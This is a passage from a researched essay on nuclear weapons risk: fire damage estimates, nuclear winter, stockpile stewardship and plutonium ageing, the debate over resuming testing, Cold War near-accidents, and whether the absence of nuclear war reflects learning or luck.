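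The SIOP-62 papers support her on one point and complicate another. Kistiakowsky, Felt and Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, all complained in 1960 and 1961 that the damage standards counted only blast, but SAC's planners left the omission in place. This could also suggest a simpler explanation, self-interest, since leaving out fire made each weapon look less destructive and so justified buying more. That explanation fits the late 1950s well but the late 1940s less well, because bombs were scarce then and counting fire would have made the small stockpile look more powerful.

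Defenders of the blast-only method reply that fire depends on weather, season, the contents of buildings and whether curtains are drawn, so an officer who has to be confident of destroying a command post cannot rely on it. That is a good reason to leave fire out of a minimum estimate of damage to one target, but a cautious estimate of how many people a war would kill would include it. Researchers working for the Pentagon developed a method for predicting fire damage in the 1980s, and Eden reports that the government came close to adopting it before dropping the effort in the early 1990s.

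### Nuclear winter

The smoke from those fires might do more harm than the fires themselves. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could block much of the sunlight over the Northern Hemisphere. The following year Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the first detailed estimate of the cooling, in *Science*, and called the result nuclear winter. The proposed chain has four links:

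1. Burning cities release soot, which absorbs sunlight strongly.
2. The heat of the fires carries the soot upwards. The sun then warms it, and it rises further into the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out and it may stay for years.
3. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so the land cools and rainfall declines.
4. Growing seasons shorten and harvests fail, including in countries that no bomb has hit.

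The idea came from outside the organisations that planned nuclear war. Crutzen studied the chemistry of the atmosphere, and several of the *Science* authors had worked on how dust storms cool the surface of Mars. By then the United States had been planning for nuclear war for more than 35 years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* argues that AI may do harm in a similar way, through disruption that spreads across connected systems, and that comparing it to the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack is misleading.

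In the 1983 calculation, a war of 5,000 megatons lowered temperatures over land to between −15 and −25 °C. The model was simple and left out the oceans, which hold heat and would moderate the cooling. Three years later Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model with more realistic geography and found a much milder effect, which many people called "nuclear autumn". More recent models have again produced severe results. Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in 2007 that 150 million tonnes of soot would cool the planet by 7 to 8 °C on average. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues calculated that the resulting famine could kill more than five billion people.

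These figures depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which is the main point in dispute. It is the product of several quantities:

soot = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel burned × soot per tonne of fuel × share reaching the stratosphere

If each of the five factors is half as large as assumed, the total falls to one thirty-second. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that very little soot rose high enough to cool the climate for long. Robock and others objected that Reisner's team had modelled a suburban part of Atlanta, with far less to burn than a dense Asian city. In 2020 a team at Livermore found that the outcome depended strongly on the amount of fuel, which suggests that both groups could be right about the cities they had in mind.

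Real fires have provided partial tests of the nuclear winter theory. In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of oil wells in Kuwait. Carl Sagan had warned that the smoke might disrupt the climate over much of Asia, but it stayed too low to do so and rain soon removed it. In 2017 smoke from forest fires in British Columbia rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres as the sun warmed it, and remained in the stratosphere for months. That supports the claim that sunlight can lift smoke into the stratosphere, where it persists, although the fires produced only a tiny fraction of the soot that nuclear winter models assume.

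The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded in 1985 that severe cooling after a nuclear war was a clear possibility but that the uncertainties were very large. At Congress's request, the Academies published a new assessment, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, in June 2025. The committee examined each stage from the choice of targets to the effects on food supplies and found important gaps in knowledge throughout, especially about how much fuel cities contain, how the fires would behave and how high the smoke would rise. It did not endorse a single figure for the soot or the cooling, and called for better data and for research groups to compare their models on the same scenarios.

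## Keeping warheads without testing them since 1992

Test explosions had served as a substitute for experience of nuclear war. When the United States stopped them in September 1992, it still had thousands of warheads, and engineers who doubted one type could no longer explode an example to find out whether it worked. GAO describes stockpile stewardship as the programme the government developed to compensate. Scientists in the programme use experiments, inspections and simulations, without nuclear explosions, to judge whether warheads still work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, runs the programme.

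Stewardship also covers safety, but most of the difficulty since 1992 has been on the "always" side of the always/never problem. A warhead that has stopped working may look just like one that works, and its owners might discover the fault only in a war.

### How a stored warhead changes

Plutonium decays, explosives and plastics deteriorate, and metals corrode. Warheads can also have design and manufacturing flaws that nobody noticed at the time, which Goodwin and Juzaitis (2006) call "birth defects" in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*. They ran the weapons work at Livermore and Los Alamos, the two laboratories that design the nuclear parts of warheads, and they expected a major surprise in the stockpile every few years.

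Engineers can replace many ageing parts, but a new part is seldom identical to the old one because factories close and materials change. For twenty years the United States relied on a limited supply of "binary" alloy, which is used to make the cases around essential warhead parts. NNSA's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) announced in November that a plant in Tennessee could make the alloy again. Scientists from Livermore and Los Alamos had first evaluated the process and the finished material, but they could not test the alloy by exploding a warhead that contained it, as they could have before 1992.

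Each such change may be harmless, but critics worried that many small changes would add up to a warhead nobody had ever tested. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, looked into this in 2009 and found "no evidence" that accumulated changes had made the deployed warheads riskier to certify (Kristensen and Oelrich 2009, *JASON and Replacement Warheads*).

### Inspections, experiments and codes

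Stewardship begins with inspection. Each year technicians withdraw some warheads of each type, take them apart and look for cracks, corrosion and other changes. They test some of the parts in the laboratory.

Inspection can show that a part has changed, but not how much the change matters during an implosion, so scientists also set off implosions without a nuclear explosion. In a hydrodynamic test they replace the weapon's plutonium with another metal, detonate the explosive around it and take X-ray pictures as the metal collapses. In a subcritical experiment they use real plutonium but keep the chain reaction from sustaining itself. Suppose that each fission causes *k* more on average. If *k* is below 1, one initial fission leads to

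total fissions = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

In a chain reaction, *k* is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. When *k* is 0.9, one fission leads to an average of ten in total, counting the first, and the reaction dies out. Above 1, the reaction grows until the material blows apart. Subcritical experiments keep *k* below 1, so they don't reproduce the conditions that matter most in a weapon. The National Nuclear Security Administration is building a machine called Scorpius to take X-ray pictures of plutonium in the last stages of implosion, but the project is late.

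Weapons scientists use computer programs, which they call codes, to relate these measurements to the performance of a whole warhead. Goodwin and Juzaitis acknowledge that many older codes contained incomplete or inaccurate physics, and that designers inserted multipliers to make them agree with test results. These codes worked best for designs that fell between ones already tested. Faster computers and better measurements have since let scientists replace some of the multipliers with physics. They check the new codes against records of old nuclear tests.

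A code adjusted to match a test will match it, so agreement proves little unless the designers set some tests aside and predict their results without further adjustment. Failed tests are especially useful for checking a code this way. In 2005 JASON urged the laboratories to put the failures and surprises of underground testing into a searchable database and use it to train new designers, most of whom would never see a test.

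Every year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia write separately to the secretary of energy. According to the National Academies, each must assess whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective, and whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing in the following year. The secretaries of energy and defense forward the assessments to the president. Separate letters allow one director to dissent from the others.

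### Fusion in the laboratory

The National Ignition Facility at Livermore lets scientists study fusion without exploding a bomb. It directs 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder, whose walls heat up and emit X-rays. The X-rays compress a capsule of hydrogen fuel until it fuses. On 5 December 2022 the fuel released more energy than the lasers had delivered, a result called ignition. The target gain is the energy released by the fuel divided by the energy delivered by the lasers. The table lists the first ignition and later records, using figures from heise online's *National Ignition Facility reports new energy record in nuclear fusion* and from IFPiLM, a Polish plasma physics institute.

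| Date | Laser energy (megajoules) | Fusion energy (megajoules) | Target gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| 30 July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
| 12 February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| 7 April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The last result was still the record in March 2026, according to *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026). It equals the energy of about two kilograms of TNT. A one-kiloton explosion releases roughly half a million times as much.

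Ignition gives scientists an intense source of neutrons and X-rays. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that on 1 October 2025 they exposed gram-sized samples of plutonium to fusion neutrons, using some plutonium from an old warhead core and some from a newly made one. They wanted to know whether a warhead would survive a nearby nuclear explosion if an enemy used nuclear weapons to defend itself, which is a narrower question than whether the warhead would explode.

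The facility's history also shows how badly good simulation codes can do when they predict something nobody has yet achieved. Livermore completed the laser in 2009, and simulations had predicted ignition within a few years, but it took thirteen. The fuel capsules turned out to be more sensitive to small flaws and uneven compression than the codes had predicted. Warheads are much larger and sturdier than the capsules, and hundreds of them worked in tests, so the error doesn't show that the codes are wrong about warheads.

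The laser is wearing out too. Debris has damaged its optics, and Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, blames delayed funding for the failure to deal with this risk in time. Livermore has temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules. It hopes to upgrade the facility by 2032 and reach fusion yields above 30 megajoules. NNSA has also signed an agreement with Pacific Fusion, which broke ground on a private fusion facility in Albuquerque in August 2026.

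### Margin and uncertainty

Scientists at the laboratories needed a common way to express how far a warhead was from failing. In 2001 they began to use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, the JASON review of the method, explain it with a petrol engine. The fuel in a cylinder burns only if the spark has enough energy. Well above that threshold, a stronger spark makes almost no difference, but close to it the engine's output drops so steeply that engineers speak of a cliff. A warhead has to get past several such thresholds in turn. The fission stage, for example, must release enough energy to set off the fusion stage. For each threshold,

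margin = expected value − minimum needed

confidence ratio = margin ÷ uncertainty

Suppose a fusion stage needs 100 units of energy and designers expect the fission stage to deliver 130, so the margin is 30. If the uncertainty is 10, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3. If new evidence doubles the uncertainty to 20, the ratio falls to 1.5, although nothing in the warhead has changed. Goodwin and Juzaitis require the ratio to be well above 1 at every threshold.

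A ratio of 3 can mean quite different things, depending on how the errors behave:

- If the uncertainty of 10 is a firm limit on the error, the warhead cannot miss this threshold.
- If it is the standard deviation of a bell curve, the chance of missing is about one in 740. Doubling the uncertainty raises that to one in 15.
- If large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, the chance could be as high as one in ten. (This figure assumes a Lorentzian curve, which has long tails, with a half-width of 10.)

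Eardley and colleagues also subtract the uncertainty before they calculate the margin. Under their convention, the same warhead would have a ratio of 2, which would fall to 0.5 if the uncertainty doubled. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless its users say how they defined margin and uncertainty.

### Who estimates the uncertainty

A car maker can start thousands of engines and count the failures. Eardley and colleagues write that there are too few data to do this for the nuclear parts of warheads, so experts estimate the uncertainty from simulations and their own judgement. They add that uncertainty is harder to quantify than margin.

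Most of these experts work for the laboratories that designed the warheads, wrote the codes and advise the president on the results. They can change the ratio by revising their estimate of the uncertainty, without measuring anything new. They could have an interest in a low estimate, which supports the claim that stewardship works, or in a high one, which supports requests for new machines, new warheads or a return to testing. These interests are not evidence that they bias their estimates, but few outsiders can check because the details are secret.

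The Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories review each other's work, and Goodwin and Juzaitis also recommend red teams like those the Drell panel had proposed, with the power to run their own studies. The laboratories can calculate a ratio only for failures that someone has thought of, and these reviewers can look for ones missing from the experts' list.

The National Academies judged the method "sound and valuable" in 2009. Their review also recorded that a senior manager at Sandia had told them quantifying uncertainty was still a goal and not yet a reality. By then NNSA had endorsed the method as its main way of certifying warheads.

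Keeping several types of warhead gives some protection against errors in these estimates. Suppose one type has a 5 percent chance of a hidden flaw that disables every warhead of that type, and another has a 10 percent chance. A country with only the first type runs a 5 percent risk of losing its whole force, but adding the second cuts the risk to 0.5 percent if the flaws are independent. JASON's *Technical Considerations for the Evolving U.S. Nuclear-Weapons Stockpile* (2015) also found a benefit in deploying a second type, even a less reliable one, but warned that the benefit disappears if the flaw is in a part both types share.

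### How long plutonium lasts

The longest argument about warhead ageing has been over the plutonium core, called the pit. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so only about 0.3 percent of it decays in a century. But each decay leaves helium in the metal and sends a uranium nucleus recoiling through it, which knocks thousands of atoms out of place. Most of these atoms settle back. To study the effects of longer ageing, scientists mix in plutonium-238, which decays far faster and produces decades of damage in a few years.

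In 2006 the laboratories estimated that most pits would last at least 85 years, according to Arms Control Wonk (2006). JASON reviewed their work in a report dated January 2007 and put the minimum for most types above 100 years. It added that the laboratories had a way to deal with the types that might not last that long. Both figures were minimums, not predictions of when pits would fail, so the gap between them was smaller than it sounds.

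JASON was more cautious in a short letter of November 2019, which NNSA (2020) sent to Congress. It saw no impending problem, but warned that the codes might not be valid for old pits. It also complained that the laboratories had not given the research enough priority. Engineers could compensate for ageing by increasing a warhead's margins, for example by changing the explosive, but such changes might take it further from tested designs. JASON urged the government to start making pits again "as expeditiously as possible".

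The latest study, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), found that plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly". Scientists had seen no relevant deterioration before 2010 but had since measured gradual changes, too small to cast doubt on current performance. JASON defines a pit's lifetime as the point at which ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin, so lifetimes differ between warhead types. The laboratories expect to update their estimates by 2030. JASON also advised caution with statistical analyses of historical data, because scientists had not designed the original measurements to detect ageing.

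NNSA released a summary of the study in August 2026 and withheld the rest. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, thinks the study may weaken the case for the government's plan to make at least 80 pits a year. The larger of the two planned plants has a provisional cost of $25 billion. A scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists goes further, reading the study as finding that ageing poses no risk to the weapons. JASON's statement, however, was about present performance, and JASON still recommended building the capacity to make pits in case problems appear later.

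The evidence on ageing gives little support for rushing to build new plutonium pits, but the argument for starting early is reasonable. The main pit factory closed in 1989, so nearly all American pits are at least 37 years old. Replacing the pits in a stockpile of roughly 3,700 warheads would take about 46 years at 80 a year, so the government could not replace them quickly if it waited for clear evidence of failure.

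### The order to resume testing

On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced on social media that he had told the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", citing other countries' testing programmes. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, but these were tests of delivery systems. *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, from Stanford's CISAC research centre, notes that no country had conducted a nuclear explosive test since North Korea in 2017.

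Trump's meaning was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025) note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear explosives, and that the United States already tests warhead parts and missiles regularly. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, called "resuming testing" responsible and said that knowing the weapons worked would make nuclear conflict less likely. On 2 November the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, had told Congress earlier that year that he would not advise testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*.

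Many weapons experts opposed a return to explosive testing. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, said there was no technical, military or political reason for it, and that preparing an underground test would take at least 36 months. Specialists quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow with their own tests and use them to catch up. The United States has conducted more than a thousand tests and China about 45, so China would probably learn more from each new test than the United States would. Russia said it would resume testing if the United States did (Fortune, 2025).

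The technical case for testing is that only an explosion can reveal a flaw that the simulation codes don't model. One test might expose a serious design error, but it would provide little evidence about the reliability of thousands of individual warheads. To show with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of them work, the laboratories would need 59 successful tests in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. Even during the Cold War, they usually tested to check a design and did not fire enough warheads of any one type to measure its reliability this way.

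In February 2026 the US government accused China of conducting a nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. China denies it. NNSA (2026) describes the alleged test as "decoupled", meaning the device exploded inside a large underground chamber, which greatly muffles the seismic signal. A hidden test of this kind would produce a weak signal, but a much smaller explosion or a minor earthquake could also produce one. Without access to the site or other evidence, outsiders can neither confirm the accusation nor rule it out. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, report that Washington was pressing for such visits in October.

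New START never restricted testing, but the end of its limits on deployed weapons in February 2026 made competition in new warheads more likely. The Trump administration has dropped earlier restrictions on developing them, according to *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article reposted by nuclear-news. This matters for stewardship because scientists can compare an old warhead with its own test results, but have to rely on tests of other designs when they assess a new one.

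By early December 2026, the United States had announced no nuclear explosive test. On 30 September, NNSA set off an underground explosion in Nevada using only chemical explosives, to improve detection of decoupled tests.

### Models with test data and models without

The warhead codes are based on data from more than a thousand real explosions. Designers can simulate an old test with a code and compare the result with the measured yield. They are most confident in designs close to those tested. Livermore is developing a new warhead, the W87-1, to be certified without a nuclear test, and can use the test record of the existing W87. JASON expected larger uncertainties in a separate proposal, which would have combined old pits with insensitive explosive they were not designed for, partly because far fewer tests had involved that combination.

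No one can run a model of nuclear war on a past nuclear war and measure its error. This applies both to nuclear winter models and to models of how leaders would behave after the first strike. Researchers can check some parts of the models, as they did when smoke from Canadian forest fires rose into the stratosphere. They can also compare several models with one another. Disagreement shows that at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence because all of them may leave out the same thing, as American damage estimates left out fire for decades.

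The designers of Castle Bravo discovered their mistake about lithium-7 only because they tested the device. A model of nuclear war could contain an equally large omission that only a war would reveal.

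## Whether the record came from learning or from luck

In the open record, nobody has set off a nuclear weapon by accident or without authority, and no state has used one in war since August 1945. Governments may have managed this because they learned enough from the substitutes for experience, or they may have run large risks and been lucky. Both could be partly true. The record is more likely to continue if governments reduced the danger than if they were lucky.

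### How long the remedies took

For each substitute, the table gives one clear warning and the time that passed before the main remedy.

| Substitute for experience | What it revealed | Years from warning to remedy | What it could not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test explosions | Fallout could reach people far outside the danger area | 9 (Castle Bravo, 1954, to the test ban, 1963) | How people would act in a war |
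| Bomber crashes | A fall could imitate most of the steps of a deliberate attack | 7 (Goldsboro, 1961, to the end of airborne alert, 1968) | The chance that the next crash would cause a nuclear explosion |
| Burned warhead parts | Charred insulation could conduct electricity | 16 (Sandia's warning, 1974, to the removal of the SRAM-A, 1990) | Every combination of damage in a real accident |
| Titan II accidents and inquiries | Leaks and simple mistakes could kill a crew or destroy a missile | 9 (the leaks of 1978 to the last missile's retirement, 1987) | Whether the warhead would withstand a long fire |
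| False alarms | Test data and a faulty chip could imitate an attack | About 1 (1979 and 1980) | Whether leaders would launch on a warning they believed |
| War plans and war games | The president had almost no alternative to a full attack | More than 15 (1960 to the late 1970s) | How a real enemy would read a limited strike |
| Calculations of fire damage | Fire could destroy several times the area that blast would | No remedy after 30 (1960 to the early 1990s) | How hundreds of cities would burn |
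| Simulation of ageing warheads | Plutonium changes slowly | None needed so far | Flaws that the codes do not model |

These intervals depend on which events one counts as the warning and the remedy. Airborne alert, for example, ended partly because missiles had made it less necessary. But the intervals vary widely, and how much the armed services had to give up for a remedy seems to explain the variation better than the size of the danger. NORAD's faults were specific and cheap to fix, and no commander had to give up a weapon or a plan. Remedies that competed with readiness for war or with new weapons took many years.

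### Learning by governments and by organisations

In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (1987) argued that the two superpowers had learned about nuclear weapons and turned some of that learning into shared rules. He found different degrees of learning in five areas: the weapons' destructive power, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of each side's forces.

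He also distinguished simple learning, in which a government changes its methods, from complex learning, in which it reconsiders its aims. Putting a coded lock on a bomb is simple learning. Accepting that a rival's ability to retaliate can make one's own country safer is complex learning, because it means giving up the aim of being able to disarm the rival. One shared rule is the September 1971 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war.

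Nye's account explains why the superpowers might have grown more careful after 1962, but it can't explain how they avoided nuclear war before they had learned much. Treaties and speeches are also only indirect evidence of lower risk. For example, Brezhnev and Carter quarreled over the false alarm of 1979 eight years after the agreement on incidents.

High reliability theory similarly holds that well-run organisations can operate hazardous systems almost without accident. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied air traffic control, an electricity company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They found leaders who put safety first, backups for people as well as machines, and constant training. They also found a culture in which junior staff could act on their own judgement, so that even the most junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck could stop a landing.

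High reliability theory fits much of the nuclear record. The officers who checked the sensors in 1979 and 1980 were well trained, and they caught the errors. But the theory's best evidence comes from organisations such as aircraft carriers, whose crews land aircraft thousands of times and get feedback from every landing, including the slightly bad ones. Crews who handle nuclear weapons get plenty of feedback about loading and maintenance but almost none about war, so they have had little chance to learn about war by trial and error.

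### Sagan's test of the two accident theories

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the rival view, normal accident theory, after Three Mile Island. He argued that complex systems whose parts fail in quick succession will have serious accidents whatever their operators do. Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety*, his 1993 book on American nuclear weapons. According to Robertson's review of the book, the main cases were the Cuban missile crisis, NORAD's warning system and the crash at Thule. Sagan used later events, such as the American alert during the 1973 Middle East war, to see whether anyone had learned from the earlier ones.

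There had been no accidental war, so he looked for near-accidents and asked how people had responded to them. Two pairs of incidents suggest that people had not learned much.

On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The wrong alarm sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear missiles. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. The interceptors were for shooting down bombers, although Robertson writes that the bear nearly caused a nuclear strike on Cuba. In October 1973, a mechanic repairing an alarm at a base in Michigan accidentally set off the whole system, and B-52 crews started their engines before the duty officer recalled them.

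The other pair is more troubling. On 28 October 1962, operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba to Florida. Someone was running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. NORAD learned that the report was false when nothing exploded at the predicted time. Seventeen years later, NORAD's own screens showed test data as a real attack.

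In *Limits of safety*, Sagan gives three reasons why organisations that manage nuclear weapons cannot be as safe as high reliability theory suggests:

- The systems are so complex that extra safety devices often create hidden faults that can defeat several safeguards at once, as the bomber at Thule could have done.
- They are tightly coupled, meaning that when one part fails, others soon follow and leave little time to step in.
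- The people in them have interests of their own, such as protecting a budget or a career, which limit what they learn from accidents.

He expected the dangers to be even greater in states that were just developing nuclear forces.

The publisher's page for *Limits of safety* quotes favourable reviews by Perrow and Bruce Blair, the former launch officer. The Berkeley researchers were less happy with the book. Todd La Porte, one of their leaders, objected that they had described how certain organisations worked unusually well, and had never promised that any organisation could prevent accidents by copying them. His complaint about the label is fair, but in making it he concedes most of Sagan's point about nuclear weapons.

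A more serious objection is that somebody caught every one of Sagan's near-accidents. Suppose a disaster requires three independent safeguards to fail in the same incident, and each fails one time in ten. Then

chance that exactly two fail = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%

chance that all three fail = 0.1³ = 0.1%

If a system has three safeguards that each fail independently in one incident out of ten, and a near-accident is an incident in which exactly two fail, there would be about 27 near-accidents for each disaster. A long list of near-accidents could therefore come from a fairly safe system. But if a hidden fault also disables all three safeguards in one incident out of a hundred, there would be only about 2.4 near-accidents for each disaster. We can't tell how safe the system is from the number of near-accidents unless we know how often such faults occur, and engineers tend to discover these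 faults late.

Sagan's cases are strong evidence against the idea that the armed services reliably learned from their mistakes, but weaker evidence that a nuclear accident was close.

### Luck or prudence

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po, thinks scholars have neglected luck. By luck he means cases in which people avoided disaster because of something outside their control, or because a control measure failed. An officer who prevents a launch by breaking the rules is lucky in this sense, but not one who prevents it by following them. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, points out that political and military leaders have long acknowledged such luck. He accuses scholars of a "survivability bias" that keeps them from taking catastrophic possibilities seriously. A 2014 report he co-wrote for Chatham House, a London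 foreign policy institute, describes a series of "disturbing close calls" behind the apparent success of deterrence.

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, disagrees. He examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since 1945 and concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful. In his view, none of the technical incidents came close to causing a nuclear explosion or war. The historian Francis Gavin (2020) similarly writes in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

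### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. According to the Brookings Institution, almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes, though some came to favor a blockade within days. Kennedy chose the blockade, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

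The Americans did not know how many nuclear weapons had already reached Cuba. Soviet troops there had short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an invasion, and nearby submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) reports that 59 of the 60 Thor missiles in Britain were ready to fire within 15 minutes during the crisis.

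On 27 October, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. According to Nautilus, two of the three senior officers thought the Americans were attacking and wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo at an aircraft carrier, but the third, Vasily Arkhipov, vetoed it. The main source is an intelligence officer on board, who recalled the events decades later. Arkhipov himself said in 1997 that the dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired tracer rounds. Another Soviet submarine commander doubted that anyone had seriously considered using the torpedo. The witnesses disagree too much for us to know how close the captain came to firing it.

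Tertrais's view fits what Arkhipov did, because a trained officer stayed calm and a rule gave him a say. But his presence on that submarine fits Pelopidas's view, since he was chief of staff to a group of four, each with a nuclear torpedo, and could have sailed on any of them. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signals its ships would use, but Soviet submariners said they never received it. Arkhipov's judgement deserves credit, but nobody had planned to rely on it for the submarine's safety.

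A less familiar case from November 1962 raises the same difficulty. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, had a code to warn of an imminent Soviet attack: two telephone calls a minute apart, with three short breaths each time. Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow, received the calls. According to Chatham House, he used his own judgement and did not inform London. Soviet police had arrested Penkovsky in October, and Cowell presumably guessed this. His decision was prudent, but it also meant withholding the warning that the code was meant to deliver.

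Writers who argue for luck often quote Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, who said "plain dumb luck" had got the country through the Cuban missile crisis. Acheson had wanted air strikes and thought the blockade gave the Soviet Union time to finish the missile sites. He meant that Kennedy was lucky to succeed with a weak policy, so his remark is poor evidence about accidents or submarines.

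Kennedy and Khrushchev were visibly frightened during the Cuban missile crisis and made concessions, which is the best evidence for Tertrais's view. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) challenges the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. Pelopidas used unpublished French sources to study how France experienced the crisis and later interpreted it, and found that some sources of overconfidence in controlling nuclear crises were especially strong there. Any lesson from 1962 may therefore not have reached governments that watched from a distance, or leaders too young to remember it.

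### Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. According to the Brookings Institution, Soviet leaders worried that the exercise might be cover for an attack, and Soviet forces loaded real warheads onto some of their aircraft. American intelligence noticed, but Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Europe, recommended against raising the alert in response.

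American officials disagreed about what the Soviet measures meant. An intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of war. In 1990 a presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence and decided that the danger might have been serious. The board thought Perroots had made the right choice by instinct, without knowing how worried Moscow was. The historian Simon Miles, who used archives from former Soviet allies, argued in 2020 that Soviet intelligence knew Able Archer was an exercise and that Soviet leaders did not panic.

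The sceptics have the better case on how close war was. Nobody has produced a document showing that the Soviet leadership considered striking first, and loading aircraft can be a precaution. But the Soviet files that would show what the leaders believed are mostly still closed. Perroots's restraint could be explained by either learning or luck, since he was cautious but lacked the information that would have shown him why caution mattered.

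### What happens when nothing goes wrong

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot meant to load twelve missiles without nuclear warheads onto a bomber, but six of the twelve they loaded were nuclear-armed. The bomber stood overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require. Before take-off, the officer responsible for checking the missiles looked only at the six under one wing, which happened to be the non-nuclear ones.

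An inquiry led by a retired general, Larry Welch, found that the Air Force's attention to nuclear weapons had declined markedly since the end of the Cold War. Bombers had not stood on nuclear alert since 1991, and moving missiles had become routine work. In May 2008 inspectors failed the bomber wing at Minot, where they found a guard playing a game on his phone. The next month the defense secretary forced out the Air Force's civilian head and its chief of staff, after learning that the service had also mistakenly shipped missile fuses to Taiwan.

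Something similar happened in 2012 at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which stores highly enriched uranium. An 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through three layers of alarmed fencing and hammered on the storage building before a guard confronted them. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) explains that the site had tried to save money by combining a new alarm system with the old one, and that the combined system produced about ten times as many false alarms as before. It calls keeping people alert to threats that almost never occur "a major challenge".

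These cases suggest that a long run without disaster can raise the risk, because people stop checking. The effect is probably much weaker for protection built into the hardware, which doesn't depend on guards and crews paying attention. A weak link melts at the same temperature whether or not anyone remembers why it is there. The warheads at Minot still had their safety devices, so the main danger was that someone might have stolen or mishandled them.

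### What 81 years can prove

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is evidence about the risk, but not very strong evidence. If the chance of nuclear war in any year is a constant *p*, then

P(81 years without nuclear war) = (1 − *p*)⁸¹

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
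| 3% | 8% | 95% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

By the method used earlier for warhead accidents, the record excludes only risks above about 3.6 percent a year at 95 percent confidence. A risk of 1 percent a year would make a nuclear war more likely than not over the next century, yet it would produce a record like the present one almost half the time. Someone who initially thought 0.1 and 1 percent equally likely should now think the lower figure only about 68 percent likely.

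The risk can't really have been constant. Kennedy later put the odds that the Soviet Union would go to war in October 1962 at between one in three and even. If the risk of nuclear war that year was one in three, and half a percent in each of the other 80 years, the chance of getting through would be

2/3 × 0.995⁸⁰ ≈ 45%

That is almost the same as with a steady 1 percent, although the risk in an ordinary year is half as high. Nobody can tell from the years without war whether they included one very dangerous fortnight or a moderate danger that never went away.

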